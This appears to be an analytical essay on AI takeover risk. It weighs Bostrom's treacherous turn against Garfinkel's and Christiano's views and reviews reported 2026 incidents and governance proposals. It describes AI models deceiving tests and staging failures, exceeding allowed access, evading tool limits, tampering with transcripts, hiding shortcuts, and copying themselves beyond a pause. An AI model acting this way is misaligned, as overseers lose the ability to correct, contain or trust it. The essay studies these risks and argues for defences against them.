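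Suppose developers think there is a one in five chance that their system is waiting for an opportunity to turn on them. If such a system would pass every test, the chance is still one in five after a million clean results, because a safe system would pass them too. But if it would fail 1% of tests, 100 clean results reduce the chance to about 8%, and 500 to about 0.2%. The argument therefore requires either almost perfect concealment or tests that the system can distinguish from real use.

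Bostrom also describes a stranger version, in which the AI expects its developers to replace it with a successor that has a similar goal. It might then deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the successor more. Trial and error would mislead the engineers, because they would be learning from a staged mistake. The AI would have to predict their reasoning very well, so this problem is unlikely in early systems.

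In another version, the AI has no hidden plan at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Inspectors searching the AI for a hidden plan before then would have found none. They would have had to notice that its goal was wrong while it was still behaving well.

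### A jump, or only speed?

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that three claims in Bostrom's case depend on a discontinuity: that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people can't solve the alignment problem (giving AI the goals its makers intend) through trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Without a discontinuity, the leading system would have rivals of nearly equal ability, and people would presumably have caught weaker systems trying to deceive them.

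Some readers of *Superintelligence* object that Bostrom's argument needs only fast progress, which could follow a smooth curve. He argued that AI would improve extremely quickly once it could do everything people can do. This objection seems right for the first two claims, because a lead of a few months can be decisive if takeoff is short enough, and trial and error fails whenever an attempt takes longer than the time available.

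The treacherous turn is a harder case, because even if progress is continuous, AIs that deceive badly may appear only shortly before AIs that deceive well. Suppose an AI's ability has to double four times between its first failed deceptions and deceptions that nobody can detect. If ability doubles every two years, people have eight years to study the failures. If it doubles every week, they have four weeks, which is less time than developers now need to train a large model. So Adamczewski was right that Bostrom's argument gets weaker as progress becomes more gradual, but only if "gradual" means slow enough for people to respond, not just continuous.

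*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with a researcher at the same institute who had once found Bostrom's argument convincing. Garfinkel thought the argument made most sense for a "brain in the box", a system unlike any before it that sits on a hard drive, passes a few laboratory tests and then goes out into the world. He put the chance of a jump that large below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up.

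He expected a world full of AI systems with different abilities, in which some would try to deceive people and fail long before any could cause a catastrophe through deception. He gave the example of a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object. People who kept seeing such behavior would learn that their methods produced deceptive systems. They could test remedies on simple systems, with help from other AI tools.

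Lempel raised the objection that a clever AI would not start lying until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel doubted this. Children lie a great deal even though adults often catch them, and he suspected that nobody learns to lie well without practice. Even an AI that lies well is likely to be caught if it lies often. If it gets away with 90% of its lies, and each lie carries the same independent risk, the chance that people catch at least one of 50 lies is over 99%.

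This argument is strong for large numbers of systems in ordinary use, but weaker if the practice takes place in training. There, an AI may make millions of attempts, the grader rewards the ones that succeed, and people may never look at the failures. Garfinkel also accepted that his argument is less reassuring the more sudden progress is, and he gave at least a one in three chance that technological and economic change would eventually become radically faster.

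Garfinkel had another objection, which doesn't depend on speed. The treacherous turn explains why tests might miss a dangerous goal, but not why the AI would have one. The usual explanation is that most possible goals are dangerous. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows, each open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements do so, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers choose the one arrangement with every window closed. The risk therefore depends on which goals AI training selects. Evidence from 2026 is not entirely comforting, since Højmark and colleagues found that one training run made OpenAI's o3 increasingly inclined to please its grader.

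By 2020 Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He still supported more work on AI safety. He did not think warning alone would solve the problem, since people have known about climate change for decades and have not dealt with it adequately.

### Losing control gradually

Christiano expected fairly gradual progress but still thought people might lose control. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he described two ways it could happen, neither of which needs one system to leap ahead of the others. One reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while Christiano's scenarios depend on the gap between AIs and people.

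The first way arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing thousands of messages, but it can't learn to help him decide whether he should vote for her this way, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Similarly, an AI that police use to reduce reported crime might do so by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. At first people would notice when a measure had gone wrong and choose a better one. As AI took over more of the work, they would find such problems too hard to detect, so they would hand that job to AI as well and judge the result by some other measure.

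The second way is closer to Bostrom's. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would perform well because good performance would earn them more of it. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. He thought it plausible by default, and possible though less likely even if developers tried hard to prevent it. These systems would be useful and well behaved until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a series of failures. Or nothing dramatic might happen until military leaders gave an order to an automated force and it did not obey.

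Both stories have to explain why people would not fix the problem while it was small. Christiano's most ordinary reasons are that precautions may be expensive, nobody can say exactly how large the risk is, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. The same reader of Adamczewski's summary added that a faulty system may be "aligned enough" to be worth using while it is weak. This is easy to believe, because people already rely on a lot of software they know is faulty.

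Repairs can also go wrong. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Christiano feared that people might correct small failures so well that they would see no medium-sized ones before a disaster. Engineers normally prevent large failures by correcting small ones, so his fear makes sense only if the corrections remove the symptoms and leave the cause.

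Finally, people may act too late. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that after people delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will by then be an AI that does not want the change undone.

These answers show how early warnings could fail to help, but not that they probably will. Another commenter on Adamczewski's summary imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will be easier to align, and was confident only that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough. The reader who wrote "aligned enough" expected people to cope, but admitted that this was mostly general faith in humanity and that nobody had a good account of how people would do it.

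### What the failures of 2026 looked like

Christiano thought that in a fast takeoff the same problems would arise inside an AI company instead of across the world. AI companies are now finding many early failures. In late September, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

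Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples from October. Its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

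This is much closer to what Garfinkel expected than to Bostrom's story, in which all the signs are good just before the turn. The models misbehaved, often clumsily, while they were still weak enough for people to stop them. Their misbehavior is a warning to anyone who builds a far more capable system with similar methods.

Anthropic was slow to find the failures. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, begun after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In all four cases, Claude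 was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error meant the access was real. These incidents are therefore better evidence of poor containment and slow detection than of a plot by the model.

A seven-month delay is tolerable when progress is slow. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is now, seven months would bring almost six years of progress at the present pace, and the faulty model would be several generations out of date before anyone knew about the fault.

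AI can shorten the delay. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Reading those at one minute each would take a person more than 75 years of full-time work. Claude reviewed them instead, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. But Anthropic had to trust Claude to report on Claude. Finding the known incidents again helped check that the search worked, but only for kinds of faults that people had already recognised.

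Failures may also become harder to see. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee them. Searching transcripts also works only if the transcripts are accurate, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs. Investigators noticed, as Garfinkel would have expected with early attempts, but a more capable system might tamper more skillfully.

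Training penalized the model for mentioning shortcuts, so it mentioned fewer. This didn't require a secret plan. The result is worrying because an ordinary attempt to improve a model's behaviour can disable the method people use to check that behaviour. It is also a small, real example of what Christiano warned about, which is selecting systems that seem nice.

AI companies did respond to the failures they found. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack. These were serious steps for companies in a race, but they mostly contained the models or gave the companies more time. Removing a model's internet access prevents it from breaking into websites but doesn't make it less likely to try if access is restored.

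### Can AI speed up the repairs?

If AI sped up safety research tenfold along with everything else, a short takeoff would leave time for many more attempts. Chan and colleagues give some reason for hope, reporting that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. In some situations, AI also predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work.

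The failures were "well-characterized", as the title says. People had already named them and found ways to measure them, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try another. In Christiano's terms, reducing a measured failure is like persuading Bob, while deciding which failures matter, or whether a measure has stopped working, is more like helping Bob decide how to vote.

AI's success at predicting which ideas will work suggests that it may acquire some of this judgment. But people can check those predictions by running experiments, whereas they may not learn whether a safety proposal would control a superintelligence until one exists. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to spend time checking any safety research they hand to such systems.

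Safety research could fall behind even while AI speeds it up. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up work that needs human judgment. If nine-tenths of the work of making AI more capable is measurable, that work becomes about 5.3 times as fast. If only half of safety research is measurable, it becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Safety researchers would then get more done each month than they do now, but less before each new generation of models arrives.

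The same mismatch affects other defences, though Chan and colleagues expect it to be smaller in computer security, because AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the concern to laws and institutions, which people normally improve slowly, through debate and trial and error. Superintelligence could help with some of this, but only after people had worked out how to give it the right goals.

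### Visibility, speed limits and the ability to stop

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 through a Cambridge University programme. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity. They think governments should prepare now for an intelligence explosion, because there may be no time to write rules after one starts, though they don't claim that one is certain.

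Their estimate of how little time there might be starts from AI that can do all AI research. They take their figures for the returns to research from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates in three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9. If software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out limits on chips and data, and for two of the three fields the range of uncertainty extends below 1, where progress would not accelerate. It is reasonable to prepare for this scenario, though it doesn't deserve much confidence as a forecast.

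They also argue that automation could weaken oversight before anything else goes wrong. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI with the wrong goals might also "poison" the development of its successors. The usual remedy, replacing a faulty model with a better one, would then fail because the faulty model would have helped to build its replacement.

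Their first proposal is visibility. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide spending between people and chips, and what internal incidents occur. Independent evaluators might test systems before companies used them internally, or auditors might work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. This seems the easiest proposal to defend, because it would help show whether an explosion was under way and would be a small burden if none came. It would also have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic found one of its own incidents only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator.

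The second is a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit" in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Suppose that a company could make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks, but the rules allowed that much only every three months. The company would have about eight weeks for tests and repairs before the next step. A rival that ignored the rule for a year would make about ten years' worth of progress while the company made four. The paper therefore also recommends that governments develop ways to verify that others are complying. Verification, if it works, is the obvious answer to Vinge's 1993 argument that a ban would only ensure that somebody else succeeded first.

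Lorica opposes a single speed limit for AI, and one difficulty with such a limit is choosing what to measure. A limit on pretraining loss, for example, would have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3. A limit based on test scores would give companies a reason to make their models look weak, and a model that was hiding its abilities would look weak even if the company tested it honestly.

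The third proposal is to make it possible to stop the research. Governments, AI companies and data centre operators would plan how to pause particular research workloads, and some of the research would run on networks with no outside connection. Good doubted that having a person at the power switch would be enough, because a machine could influence that person. An operator outside the AI company would be somewhat harder to influence. The operator would still have to know when to act, which was Wiener's problem, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion. A pause would also be of little use once an AI had copied itself to computers that the operator doesn't control.

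They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies. Delay would also postpone new medicines and other benefits. These objections are stronger against speed limits than against reporting rules, and would matter most if a government imposed strict limits long before they were needed.

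Smith, writing in November about the debate in general and not this paper, said he was increasingly sceptical of arguments over whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He expects advanced AI to be just as powerful by 2040 without an explosion. If he is right, a speed limit only postpones the danger, though the delay is still useful if people use it to learn from failures. Naam estimates that the feedback loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself, which raises doubt about whether a limit is needed yet. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. AI companies hold most of the data that would show how close the threshold is, and they could publish much of it without waiting for a law.
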